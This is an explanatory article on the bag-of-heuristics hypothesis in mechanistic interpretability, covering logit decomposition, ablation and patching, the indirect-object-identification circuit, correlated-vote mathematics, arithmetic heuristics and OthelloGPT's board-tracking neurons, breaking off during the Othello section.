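# Neural networks as bags of heuristics: how unreliable rules add up, correct each other and fail

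## What the hypothesis says and the terms it uses

According to the bag-of-heuristics hypothesis, a trained neural network that plays a board game or adds two numbers uses a large stock of simple rules rather than one orderly procedure. Each rule, called a heuristic, responds to some pattern in the input and is often but not always right. The network's answer is the one the rules favour once their contributions are added up. In computing, a bag is an unordered collection, and the name reflects the claim that no master procedure decides which rule applies when. The hypothesis belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to work out what a network computes from its internal numbers. Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

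### How a transformer adds up an answer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. To compute the logits, the model starts with a vector at each token position, a long list of numbers that encodes the token. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The running total is called the residual stream, and every part of the model acts on it through addition (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

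Attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, combines their information according to those weights, transforms the mixture with a fixed matrix and adds the result to the stream. Separate matrices determine the weights and what the head adds, so either can change without the other. The rest of each layer, often called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), consists of neurons. A neuron compares the stream with a fixed pattern, and a closer match produces a larger activation. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by that activation and adds it to the stream. A single neuron is thus rather like an if-then rule. Heads, neurons and whole layers all count as components.

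At the last position the model multiplies the finished stream by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. Since multiplication distributes over addition, the logit of a token *w* splits into parts:

$$\text{logit}(w) \approx x_0 \cdot u_w + \sum_{l,h} a_{l,h} \cdot u_w + \sum_{l} m_l \cdot u_w$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting vector, $a_{l,h}$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ adds, $m_l$ is the total that the neurons in layer $l$ add, and $u_w$ is the unembedding vector for *w*. The term $m_l$ is itself a sum of one vector per neuron.

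The sum is approximate because of layer normalisation, a step before the unembedding that centres the vector and divides it by the standard deviation of its entries. That divisor depends on everything in the stream. Ferrando and colleagues explain that treating it as a constant for a given input makes the step linear, so the contributions can be added. This does little harm when comparing contributions within a single run, because the divisor rescales them all equally. It matters more when a component is removed, because that changes the divisor and therefore every remaining contribution.

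Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a component's contribution of +2 to the correct answer's logit can be interpreted only by comparison with what it added to the logits of the wrong answers. The useful quantity is the margin, which is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong answers. A negative margin means the model's top answer is wrong. Each component raises or lowers the margin by some amount.

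However, the sum includes only what each component adds directly to the output. A head in an early layer may add nothing useful to any logit and still be indispensable, because a later head depends on its result.

### Tools for looking inside

The simplest tool, the logit lens, multiplies the residual stream partway through the model by the unembedding matrix. The result is a provisional set of logits, the prediction the model would make if it skipped all its later layers. These predictions are implausible in some models, but where the method works, it shows how the answer develops layer by layer. Multiplying a single component's output by the same matrix measures that component's direct contribution to the logits.

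A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recover some fact from a model's internal activations, such as whether a given square on a game board is empty. An accurate probe can be weak evidence about the model, because the probe may have learned the task itself. Some researchers therefore also train it on scrambled labels for comparison. Ferrando and colleagues point out that even when the activations contain the information, probing gives no evidence that the model uses it.

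To find out what a model uses, researchers have to interfere with it. In ablation, they replace a component's output with something uninformative and measure what changes. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output over many inputs, or its output on a single different input. Zero is an arbitrary value that later components may never have received in training, and Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that using it gave noisy results. They used averages instead, which remove whatever varies between inputs (which name a head is passing on) and keep what stays constant (that it is passing on a name).

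Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run of a model with the value from another run. For example, researchers might run a model on "Paris is in", save one internal value, and then substitute it when running the model on "Rome is in". If the prediction changes from "Italy" to "France", the patched component carried the information that decided the answer. Researchers use such experiments to propose a circuit, a subset of components and connections that is supposed to explain one behaviour. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda calls the term "fairly fuzzy and poorly defined", and notes that almost every part of a model usually contributes a little to any behaviour while a few parts contribute far more. Deciding which parts to include in a circuit is therefore partly a matter of judgement.

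### Three claims in one

The hypothesis consists of three claims, and evidence for one need not support the others. The first is that many local rules affect any single output, each responding to a narrow pattern. The second is that each rule is unreliable, so a model relying on it alone would often be wrong. The third is that the output is still mostly right because the rules add up and correct each other.

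Subtraction shows how this could work. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron that raises the scores of answers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction is in that range. For 226 − 68, this neuron doesn't help the network choose 158 over 157. But suppose an imaginary network has two more rules, one for answers ending in 8 and one for answers between 140 and 160, and each of the three rules adds one point to every number it covers. Then 158 gets three points and no other number gets more than two, so the network gives the right answer even though no part of it has done the subtraction.

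A child solving 226 − 68 on paper starts with the units, borrows, then moves one column to the left and repeats. This is a compact algorithm, because a few lines of instructions cover numbers of any length. Memorisation is the opposite extreme, where a stored link between "226 − 68" and "158" is useless for 227 − 68. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the language models they studied use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". A bag of heuristics can solve problems that never came up in training, because a rule about a range covers many pairs of numbers, but it is not guaranteed to solve all of them.

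A bag of heuristics has no sharp boundary with memorisation or with algorithms. A rule so narrow that it responds to only one prompt is a memorised answer. The boundary with algorithms is harder to draw. The adding circuit in a computer chip is clearly an algorithm, but it consists of gates that each perform a trivial operation, many of them at the same time. Someone who watched the gates one by one would see many local rules and no procedure. The circuit differs from a bag of heuristics because its gates are exact and a short description can generate the whole circuit for numbers of any size. Finding many local rules inside a network is therefore not enough to establish the hypothesis. Researchers also have to show that the rules are unreliable and, ideally, that no short description generates them.

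Cancellation and correction can look identical when components' contributions are added up. Cancellation means only that the contributions have opposite signs, whereas correction means that a later component responds to an earlier one's output by opposing it. For example, the phrase "All's fair in love and" should continue with "war", but in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, earlier components can raise the logit of "love" because the word has just appeared, and a later attention head lowers it. With invented numbers, the earlier components might add 2 and the head subtract 2. Ablating the earlier components shows whether the head is correcting them, because its contribution would fall to zero if it were responding to them and stay at minus 2 if it opposed "love" regardless. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that the actual head corrects.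 It detects that the model is about to repeat a word from the context, attends to that word and lowers its logit, so without the earlier push it has nothing to suppress.

Correction in this sense is a mechanism and carries no promise of improvement. A component can "correct" an earlier one that was right.

### The phrase and its strong form

The phrase predates the measurements. Around 2020, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote that systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) looked like "a grab bag of heuristics". He expected the heuristics to become more general as systems grew more powerful, without ever separating neatly into a goal, a model of the world and a search procedure. In July 2024, a group that had analyzed the internals of a transformer trained on the board game Othello used the phrase for a specific mechanism. Their best guess was that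 the network works out the state of the board from many independent local rules. Nikankin and colleagues used the phrase in the subtitle of their paper on arithmetic that October.

A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, also from 2024, argues for the strongest form of the hypothesis, that a neural network is entirely a bag of heuristics and that more capable systems only need to learn and combine more of them. It defines a heuristic as "a local, interpretable, and simple function" learned from the training data, such as a Boolean operation, arithmetic or a table lookup. Each layer contains several heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. Networks could still plan and search, but these abilities would also be built out of heuristics.

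This definition doesn't require the rules to be unreliable. A perfectly accurate logic gate would qualify, and so would the adding circuit in a chip. The strong form therefore drops the most distinctive of the three claims. It also becomes so general that it fits any computation, since, as the post's author concedes, any computation can be broken down into simple functions if the bag is large enough. The author then makes a narrower prediction, that people will be able to understand the resulting breakdown. This may be true, but it doesn't follow from the rest of the hypothesis. Every logic gate in a computer is easy to understand, yet a list of all the gates would explain very little about what the computer is doing. The version with unreliable rules is more modest, and a test could show it to be false.

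### Mary, John and the drink

Much of what researchers know about components that oppose or replace one another comes from a single toy task called indirect object identification. A model reads "Mary and John went to the shop; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject, whose name has appeared twice. Researchers usually score the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name.

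GPT-2 small is good at this task. Wang and colleagues tested it on 100,000 such sentences, and it preferred the right name to the other name in 99.3% of them, with an average logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a much lower accuracy, 79.7%, most likely because it scored the answers differently. Nanda notes that the logit difference compares only the two names and does not show whether a word such as "the" outranks both. It therefore equals the margin only when the other name is the highest-scoring wrong answer.

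Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups. Some early heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this signal to steer the attention of the name movers away from "John". The name movers are three late heads that attend to the names in the sentence and copy what they attend to into the output, so they copy "Mary". Because the S-inhibition heads act by changing where other heads attend, counting only direct contributions to the logits would miss most of their importance.

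Two more heads attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues named them negative name movers and guessed that they help the model hedge, which reduces its loss when it is confidently wrong. McDougall and colleagues later gave a fuller explanation: these are the same heads that suppress "love" in "All's fair in love and", and they lower the logit of any word that earlier components are copying from the context. Here the copied word is the correct answer, so the heads make the model less likely to predict it.

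Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers by accident. They ablated all three name movers at once, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over the copying. Several of the eight most influential backup heads would be unreliable on their own. Before the ablation, four behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses and copied the second "John".

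The term "bag of heuristics" fits this circuit only in part. The circuit mainly follows a short procedure with a fixed order, in which it finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. Wang and colleagues reasonably call this an algorithm. But the step that discards the repeated name is a heuristic, and they showed how to make it fail. When they inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When a sentence of the same form mentioned John again instead, the error rate was 0.4%. Their account of the circuit is also incomplete. Its 26 heads preserve 87% of the logit difference when every other head is ablated, but the researchers found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

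The same task shows what happens when a model has learned one rule but not yet the rule that opposes it. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) followed Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints saved throughout training. Early in training, the models became worse than chance. The 160-million-parameter model fell to 31.7% accuracy in choosing the right name, even as its general ability to predict text steadily improved. Dahiya and Blondin found a set of heads that were already copying the repeated name into the output. Replacing these heads' outputs with an average improved the logit difference in all four models tested. In the 160-million-parameter model, the head that would later lower the repeated name's logit was still barely active, giving the name's second mention less than 1% of its attention. When Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the corresponding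 head's fully trained parameters into early checkpoints of three models, the models recovered between 35% and 68% of the improvement that training would eventually bring. The transplant shows that this head opposes the repeated name, but does not by itself show that the head responds to the copying heads, which correction would require.

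## What a sum of unreliable rules predicts about errors

A network can be accurate even if each of its rules is barely better than a coin toss, provided the rules make mistakes on different inputs. To calculate how much this condition matters, suppose $n$ rules affect an answer, and each contributes to the margin between the correct answer and its strongest rival. Across many inputs, each rule's contribution has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The mean is positive because the rules help on average, but if $\sigma$ is much larger than $\mu$, each rule often reduces the margin. The correlation between any two rules' contributions is $\rho$, which is positive if the rules tend to go wrong on the same inputs.

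### From many weak rules to one answer

On average the contributions add up to $n\mu$. Each rule adds $\sigma^2$ to the variance of the sum, and each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of rules adds $\rho\sigma^2$, which makes $\sigma^2(n(1-\rho) + n^2\rho)$ in all. The network gives a wrong answer when the sum is below zero. If the sum follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the probability of this is

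$$P(\text{error}) = \Phi\left(\frac{-n\mu}{\sigma\sqrt{n(1-\rho)+n^2\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

Suppose, for illustration, that $\mu = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$. A single rule then pushes towards the wrong answer 46% of the time. A hundred independent rules ($\rho = 0$) together give a wrong answer 16% of the time, and a thousand do so only 0.08% of the time. The total's mean grows in proportion to $n$, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, because the rules' mistakes partly cancel.

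Now let $\rho$ be 0.01, a correlation small enough to escape notice in most data. The error rate for a thousand rules jumps from 0.08% to 17%, and no number of rules brings it below 16%. To see why, split each rule's contribution into three parts:

$$X_i = \mu + \sigma\sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here $U$ is a random disturbance that is the same for every rule on a given input, while $\varepsilon_i$ is private noise that affects only rule $i$. Both have mean zero and standard deviation one. For a thousand rules, the sum is 100, plus $100U$, plus private noise with a standard deviation of about 31. Adding rules shrinks the private noise relative to the rest of the sum, but it scales the useful 100 and the harmful $100U$ equally. Once the private noise is negligible, the network errs whenever $U$ is below −1, which happens 16% of the time.

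The exact floor depends on the bell-curve assumption. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet’s Jury Theorem*, notes that individual accuracies and pairwise correlations are usually compatible with infinitely many joint distributions. Under one of the distributions he derives, positive correlation makes a group less accurate and negative correlation makes it more accurate. Under another, correlation has no effect. The 16% is therefore an example of what shared error can do, and real networks shouldn't be expected to match it.

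### Juries and weighted votes

The same mathematics underlies Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which concerns a group choosing between two options by majority vote. If every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the voters' mistakes are independent, larger groups are more likely to be right, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls the conclusion about near-certainty untenable. Voters who never influence each other still share evidence, a language and perhaps a hot, noisy room, and these common causes make their mistakes correlated. In a more realistic version of the theorem, accuracy still rises with group size, but it levels off at roughly the probability that the shared circumstances favour the truth.

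In a network, the obvious common cause is the input, since all the rules respond to the same prompt or the same board. *Odds Law* (2026) describes the effect of correlation by calculating how many independent voters would be equivalent to $n$ voters with correlation $\rho$, which is $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$. With a correlation of 0.01, a thousand rules are equivalent to 91 independent ones, and adding more rules never raises that number above 100. This is why the floor in the illustration equals the error rate of a hundred independent rules. The floor disappears if new rules are increasingly unrelated to the old ones. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) shows that a suitable voting rule still converges on the right answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small as their number grows.

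Whole language models show how damaging shared mistakes can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

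A network can also give some rules more weight than others. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider five independent voters, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60% of the time. A simple majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than following one of the better voters alone. The best method is right 92.7% of the time. It gives each voter a weight proportional to $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is that voter's probability of being right. Under these weights, the two better voters decide the outcome when they agree, and the majority of the other three decides it when they don't.

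This formula suits a transformer well because the rules add to logits, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. The optimal weights are defined on the same scale. A rule that is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so it counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

### Why correction can matter more than adding rules

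In the earlier example, a thousand rules with a correlation of 0.01 had an error rate of 17%. Doubling the number of rules would lower that rate only to about 16.5%. If a later component instead removed 70% of the shared error, $100U$ would become $30U$ and the private noise would stay the same. The error rate would then fall to about 1.1%, which is lower than any number of additional rules of the same kind could bring it.

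This works only if the component is selective, which requires some information about when the rules are misfiring. Subtracting 70% of everything the rules had added would shrink every margin to 30% of its size without changing its sign, so the error rate would stay at 17%. The component can also overcorrect. Removing 200% of the shared error would turn $100U$ into $-100U$, which is just as bad.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) derives a floor on the combined error rate of voters who are all equally accurate and equally correlated. For voters who are right 54% of the time with a correlation of 0.01, the floor is the same 16%, even with the best possible way of combining the votes. In that setting, a corrector could not get below 16% using the rules' outputs alone and would need other information from the input.

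Other patterns of error can be detected from the votes. Shapley and Grofman imagine three voters, one of whom, nobody knows which, is always wrong. If the other two are each right 75% of the time, a majority vote is right 56% of the time. But a unanimous vote must be wrong, because it includes the voter who is always wrong. Following a split majority and reversing a unanimous one raises the accuracy to 62.5%. No set of fixed weights can do this, because whether to reverse a vote depends on the other votes. This dependence distinguishes correction from cancellation, and only measurement can show whether later layers of real models correct errors this way in ordinary use.

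### AND and OR

Some rules combine by AND, which treating them as votes leaves out. In the subtraction 226 − 68, the imaginary rules required the answer to lie between 150 and 180, lie between 140 and 160, and end in 8. Adding logits is a natural way to combine such conditions, because softmax turns sums of logits into products of probabilities. If one rule gives an answer a very negative score, the other rules can hardly make up for it.

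Other rules combine by OR, so satisfying one of them is enough. For example, the next word in a text may be plausible because it continues an English sentence or because it continues a Russian one, and hardly any word does both. Adding the rules' scores can work even though each rule penalizes the other language's words. If each rule subtracts the same large amount from every word in the other alphabet, every ordinary word gets exactly one penalty, and these equal penalties cancel in the softmax. Only a word that mixes the alphabets gets two. A large model more probably identifies the language early on and uses that signal to switch on the appropriate rules, so it doesn't have to learn arithmetic separately in English and Russian.

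Addition also double-counts inputs that satisfy both rules in an OR. Suppose two rules each output 1 when they apply and 0 when they don't. Their sum is 2 when both apply, but an exact OR would give 1. A network can fix this with a third unit that subtracts 1 whenever both rules apply. Someone inspecting the network would then find a later unit opposing earlier ones, although no rule had made a mistake. Opposing contributions are therefore poor evidence that a rule is unreliable unless researchers also know what each rule was supposed to detect.

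When rules combine by AND, one rule that misfires strongly can eliminate the right answer, and a missing rule leaves too many candidates. Without the rule for answers ending in 8, for example, every number from 150 to 160 would tie for first place. When rules combine by OR, of which memorisation is the extreme case, a missing rule causes errors only on inputs that no other rule covers.

### Five predictions and a rival explanation

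Errors are evidence for the hypothesis only if a competing explanation predicts different errors. The main alternative is a noisy algorithm, a correct procedure that random disturbances sometimes disrupt.

If a network adds up many rules, its errors should cluster at small margins. With a hundred independent rules, the average margin in the illustration is 10, and 86% of the errors have margins between −10 and 0. A noisy algorithm should produce the same pattern, just as a person with an inaccurate tape measure mostly makes mistakes when comparing planks of nearly the same length, so the pattern can't distinguish between the two explanations.

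Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, found a way to separate the two explanations. They asked language models questions such as which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m. Accuracy dropped sharply when the quantities were nearly equal, as both explanations predict. When nearly equal quantities have different units, the larger number comes with the smaller unit, so two crude cues (which number is larger and which unit is larger) favor different answers. They then tested which facts about a question best predicted how strongly a model preferred one answer. When Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, compared metric lengths that differed by a factor of less than about 1.6, the true ratio explained 2.2% of the variation in its preferences, while a combination of the two cues explained 76.3%.

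The 2.2% is weak evidence by itself, because the true ratios hardly vary among such close pairs. The 76.3% is stronger evidence, because noise in an exact comparison would not be expected to follow the cues. Sasaki and colleagues also replaced the parts of the model's activations that encoded the differences in number and unit, and its answers shifted as predicted more often than when they replaced the parts that encoded the converted lengths. Their tests rank only the explanations they tried, and they acknowledge that the tests don't identify the underlying circuit.

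Errors should also recur wherever the same rules misfire together, a pattern that purely random noise would not predict. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) describes a clear case in how Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B add numbers. The models write the digits of a sum from left to right, so before writing the first digit of 147 + 255 they need to know whether the tens column will produce a carry. They behave as if this depended only on the two tens digits. Those digits are enough if they add up to 10 or more (a carry) or to 8 or less (no carry), but here they add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units. Baeumel and colleagues wrote five sets of 100 additions with different patterns of carrying, and the models struggled on exactly the two sets in which the tens digits added up to 9.

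They also calculated that a rule with this blind spot, guessing at random whenever the digits add up to 9, would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. The models scored between 94.6% and 98.0%. But the calculation treats all 19 possible digit sums as equally common, when 9 is the most common, produced by 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. With random digits, the expected score is about 95%. That is still within the measured range, but the match is weaker evidence than it first appears, and the pattern across the five sets is better evidence. Even that pattern doesn't establish that the models use a bag of heuristics, because looking one column ahead is itself a short procedure, and an algorithm with a missing step fails as predictably as a set of rules.

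A bag of heuristics should do worst on rare configurations, because training is unlikely to produce rules for patterns that almost never appear in the data. In the illustration, the error rate is 31% if only 25 independent rules apply to an unusual input, compared with 16% if a hundred do. Rarity alone shouldn't raise a noisy algorithm's error rate, but rare inputs are often harder too. For example, a carry through five columns is unusual and also takes more steps, each of which noise could disrupt. A fair test therefore has to compare rare and common inputs that require the same number of steps.

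Removing one type of rule should lower accuracy somewhat on the inputs where that type applies, and have little effect elsewhere. Halving a set of a hundred independent rules raises the error rate from 16% to 24%, still far better than guessing. Removing a necessary step from an algorithm should lower accuracy much more on all inputs that depend on it. This is probably the sharpest difference between the two explanations, but self-repair can obscure it. When backup heads take over from ablated ones, as in the task with Mary and John, a small loss of accuracy doesn't show that the original heads were only a few of many contributing to the answer.

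Finally, strengthening reliable components should repair errors. Suppose that, of a hundred independent rules, 20 have a mean contribution of 0.3 and 80 have a mean of 0.05, all with a standard deviation of 1. The error rate is again 16%. Doubling the contributions of the 20 better rules lowers it to 10%, and the best factor, six, lowers it to 8%. An improvement would also fit a noisy algorithm, because amplifying whatever carries the signal helps against noise from any source. And if training has already found the best weights, no simple rescaling can help on average. Repairs should then be possible mainly on types of input that had little influence in training.

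### Whether any network could fail the test

The strong form of the hypothesis fits any computation, so no experiment could refute it. Its defenders could make it testable by setting limits in advance, for example on how many other rules a rule may depend on or how many rules a layer may contain. Tighter limits would make the claim easier to refute.

The version of the hypothesis with unreliable rules can already be proved false, because researchers might find parts that are always right about what they detect, or errors unrelated to misfiring rules. But "unreliable" needs a careful definition. Sasaki and colleagues count a cue as a heuristic if a decision based on that cue alone would sometimes be wrong. By this standard, almost any part of an exact algorithm is a heuristic too. The rule "carry if the tens digits add up to 10 or more" is never wrong when it applies, yet someone who used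 no other rule would get 147 + 255 wrong. This rule is only incomplete, whereas the hypothesis requires rules that are mistaken. A better test is whether a part is often wrong about what it appears to compute. To apply this test, researchers first have to work out what the part computes, and a poor interpretation can make an exact part look unreliable.

### An algorithm that runs in parallel

A deeper objection is that a network's local rules may really be an algorithm run in parallel, like the adding circuit in a computer chip. Adding two binary numbers on paper means carrying from column to column, so longer numbers take more steps. Computer scientists know another method, the constant-depth adder, which takes the same few steps however long the numbers are. It works out every carry at once. A carry enters column $i$ if, in some column $j$ to its right, both digits are 1, and every column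 between them contains at least one 1 to pass the carry along:

$$c_i = \bigvee_{j<i}\Big(a_j \wedge b_j \wedge \bigwedge_{j<k<i}(a_k \vee b_k)\Big)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the digits of the two numbers, $\wedge$ means AND and $\vee$ means OR. The circuit has a separate check for every pair of columns.

Transformers have a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps they can take before producing an answer. Even an exact algorithm inside one may therefore have to take this parallel form. The errors that Baeumel and colleagues found show what an incomplete version could look like. In decimal addition, a carry reaches the hundreds if the tens digits add up to at least 10, or if they add up to 9 and the units digits add up to at least 10. Mistral and Gemma behave as if they make only the first check.

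Complexity theory, the study of the resources that computations need, provides a criterion for when a collection of checks is an algorithm. A circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so adding numbers of any length takes a family of circuits, one for each size. Without further restrictions, the circuits could be completely different from each other, and the family could even solve problems that no computer program can, by having the answers built in. Theorists therefore often require a family to be uniform, which means that a single program can generate the circuit for every size. The constant-depth adder meets this requirement because the formula above generates all its checks.

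Modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, shows that the distinction between a bag and an algorithm matters in trained networks. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 gives 2. In networks that learn this task, groups of neurons score the possible answers with waves that peak at the correct one. A single wave also gives some wrong answers nearly as high a score, but waves of different frequencies all peak together only at the correct answer, so it stands out in their sum. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that the number of frequencies needed for a large margin between the correct answer and the others grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours on the clock. In one variant of these networks, each group acting alone would pick the wrong answer for about a third of inputs. The groups fit the hypothesis in that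 each is unreliable but their sum is right. However, "algorithm" describes them better than "bag" because they all follow one formula with different frequencies.

Uniformity doesn't literally apply to a trained network, which has only one size, but researchers can check whether the network's rules share a template. If they do, an accurate rule for one corner of a game board should have equally accurate counterparts for the other three. If the network learned its rules piecemeal, some counterparts would be less accurate or missing, and it would handle some positions correctly but fail on their mirror images. This test is also imperfect, because a network may have to learn even an exact rule separately for each corner, and a half-learned algorithm would have the same gaps and weak rules.

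## Board-game networks: local rules and their corrections

Researchers have searched most closely for local rules in a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Othello suits this work because a short program can compute the exact board state and every legal move, so researchers can check any rule they find in the network against the correct answer.

### Othello and the 8-layer model

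In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs on its central squares. Each move must flank at least one opposing disc, meaning that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of opposing discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's own. The flanked discs then change colour. One move can flank discs along several lines, and a disc may change colour many times in a game. A move can be illegal in three ways, which *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) treats separately: the square is occupied, the new disc flanks nothing, or the move would be legal only for the other player.

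In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its only input is the list of moves so far. Each move is a token that stands for one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. The input doesn't include the layout of the board or the colours of the discs. Because the moves were random, the ideal prediction gives every legal move the same probability and every illegal move none. The trained network's top prediction is almost always legal, even when a quarter of all possible games is missing from the training data, so it can't just have memorised the games.

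Li and colleagues found that probes could recover the board from the network's activations, but only probes that were small neural networks themselves. Linear probes, which just weigh and add the activations, got more than 20% of squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, discovered that linear probes work after all if the labels change with the turn. The network doesn't record discs as black or white. It records them as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "theirs". With these labels, a linear probe is right about 90.9% of squares after layer 0, 99% after layer 4 and 99.6% after layer 6. (The eight layers are numbered from 0 to 7.)

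To test whether the network uses this record, Nanda and colleagues changed it. They added a vector to the residual stream to turn one disc from "theirs" into "mine", and compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.7 errors per position without the edit and 0.1 with it. The network therefore seems to rebuild the board from the list of moves and then choose moves that are legal on that board. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, obtained similar results with newly trained networks, including some that learned a variant in which flanked discs disappear.

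The two steps overlap, however. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network increasingly often gets all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it gets the board right. They suggest that simpler cues may be enough at that stage, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changes its predictions late in the game, so such cues would supplement that representation, not replace it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) likewise describes the network as having an internal model of the board while relying on "a variety of brittle heuristics".

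### An exact rule and an unreliable one

Some of the network's rules are close to exact. Once a square is occupied it stays occupied, so to tell whether a square is blank, the network only has to detect whether the square's token has appeared in the list of moves. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a research note, traces how it does this. Each of the 60 squares seems to have exactly one neuron in layer 0 that fires when a player has just taken that square. Attention heads in the same layer supply the earlier moves. One head copies the move before the latest, another copies the one before that, and others attend to all the earlier moves of one player. After these heads have acted, Nanda and colleagues' probe distinguishes empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy. One would expect an algorithm that runs in parallel to have a complete set of such neurons.

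Colours are harder, because they depend on the order of the moves. The group that called the Othello network a bag of heuristics in July 2024 based that description partly on a neuron in layer 1, L1N421. If A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". These four squares form a straight line from the edge of the board to the centre. D4 is one of the central squares occupied from the start, which is presumably why the rule doesn't check it.

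A neuron in layer 0, L0N377, enforces part of the condition by blocking L1N421 when B4 is empty. Three attention heads search the earlier moves for B4. If B4 is there, they switch off L0N377, so L1N421 can fire.

The rule checks whether squares are occupied but not whose discs are on them. Whether it is right depends on the rest of the line. In the examples below, "mine" again means belonging to the player about to move, whose opponent has just played A4.

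| Line before A4 was played | True state afterwards | Squares the rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| B4, C4 and D4 mine, E4 theirs | All three theirs | None |
| B4 mine, C4 theirs, D4 mine | B4 and C4 theirs, D4 mine | D4 |
| B4, C4, D4 and E4 mine, F4 empty | All three mine | B4, C4 and D4 |

In the last case, the line has no opposing disc at its far end, so nothing in it changes colour. The opponent's move must have been legal because of some other line.

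The 2024 group found that when L1N421 misfires, the network still computes the colours of these squares correctly, but in later layers. The group also used a probe to follow all 64 squares through the network. In layers 0 to 4, a square's score for "theirs" often went up and down before settling at around layer 5. A sum of many unreliable rules would behave like this, with some rules pushing the score towards the wrong colour and others pushing it back.

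A procedure that starts with a rough estimate of the board and improves it in stages could produce the same ups and downs. A smaller concern is that the group trained the probe on layer 6, so it may misread earlier layers, although Nanda and colleagues found that probes trained on different layers have similar directions.

These observations don't show that later rules respond to earlier ones. Ablating L1N421 on a board where it misfires could settle this, since the later layers' push towards "mine" should shrink if they are correcting it. The 2024 group called its investigations of cancellation anecdotal, and noted that some of the opposing rules act in parallel, so it isn't accurate to say that one corrects another.

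Li and colleagues came closer to testing for correction when they changed a square's colour in a middle layer of the network. In one example, the next layer changed it back, and the new colour persisted only after they repeated the edit in later layers. The next layer may have been correcting the edit, but it also receives unedited information from earlier moves, so it might have added the original colour again even without the edit.

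### Pattern neurons and the last layer

Once the network has represented the board, it needs to detect the lines of discs that make a move legal. The 2024 group called each such arrangement a pattern and counted 1,036 of them. For example, one pattern makes G1 legal when a single opposing disc lies next to it in a certain direction with a friendly disc behind, and another makes it legal when there are two opposing discs in that direction before the friendly one.

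It then treated each neuron as a detector that is on when its activation exceeds a threshold. It rated the detectors by F1 score, which combines how often the pattern is present when the neuron is on with how often the neuron is on when the pattern is present. A perfect detector scores 1. In the second half of the network, 610 neurons scored above 0.99 across 60,000 boards. Each detected a group of patterns that all make the same move legal.

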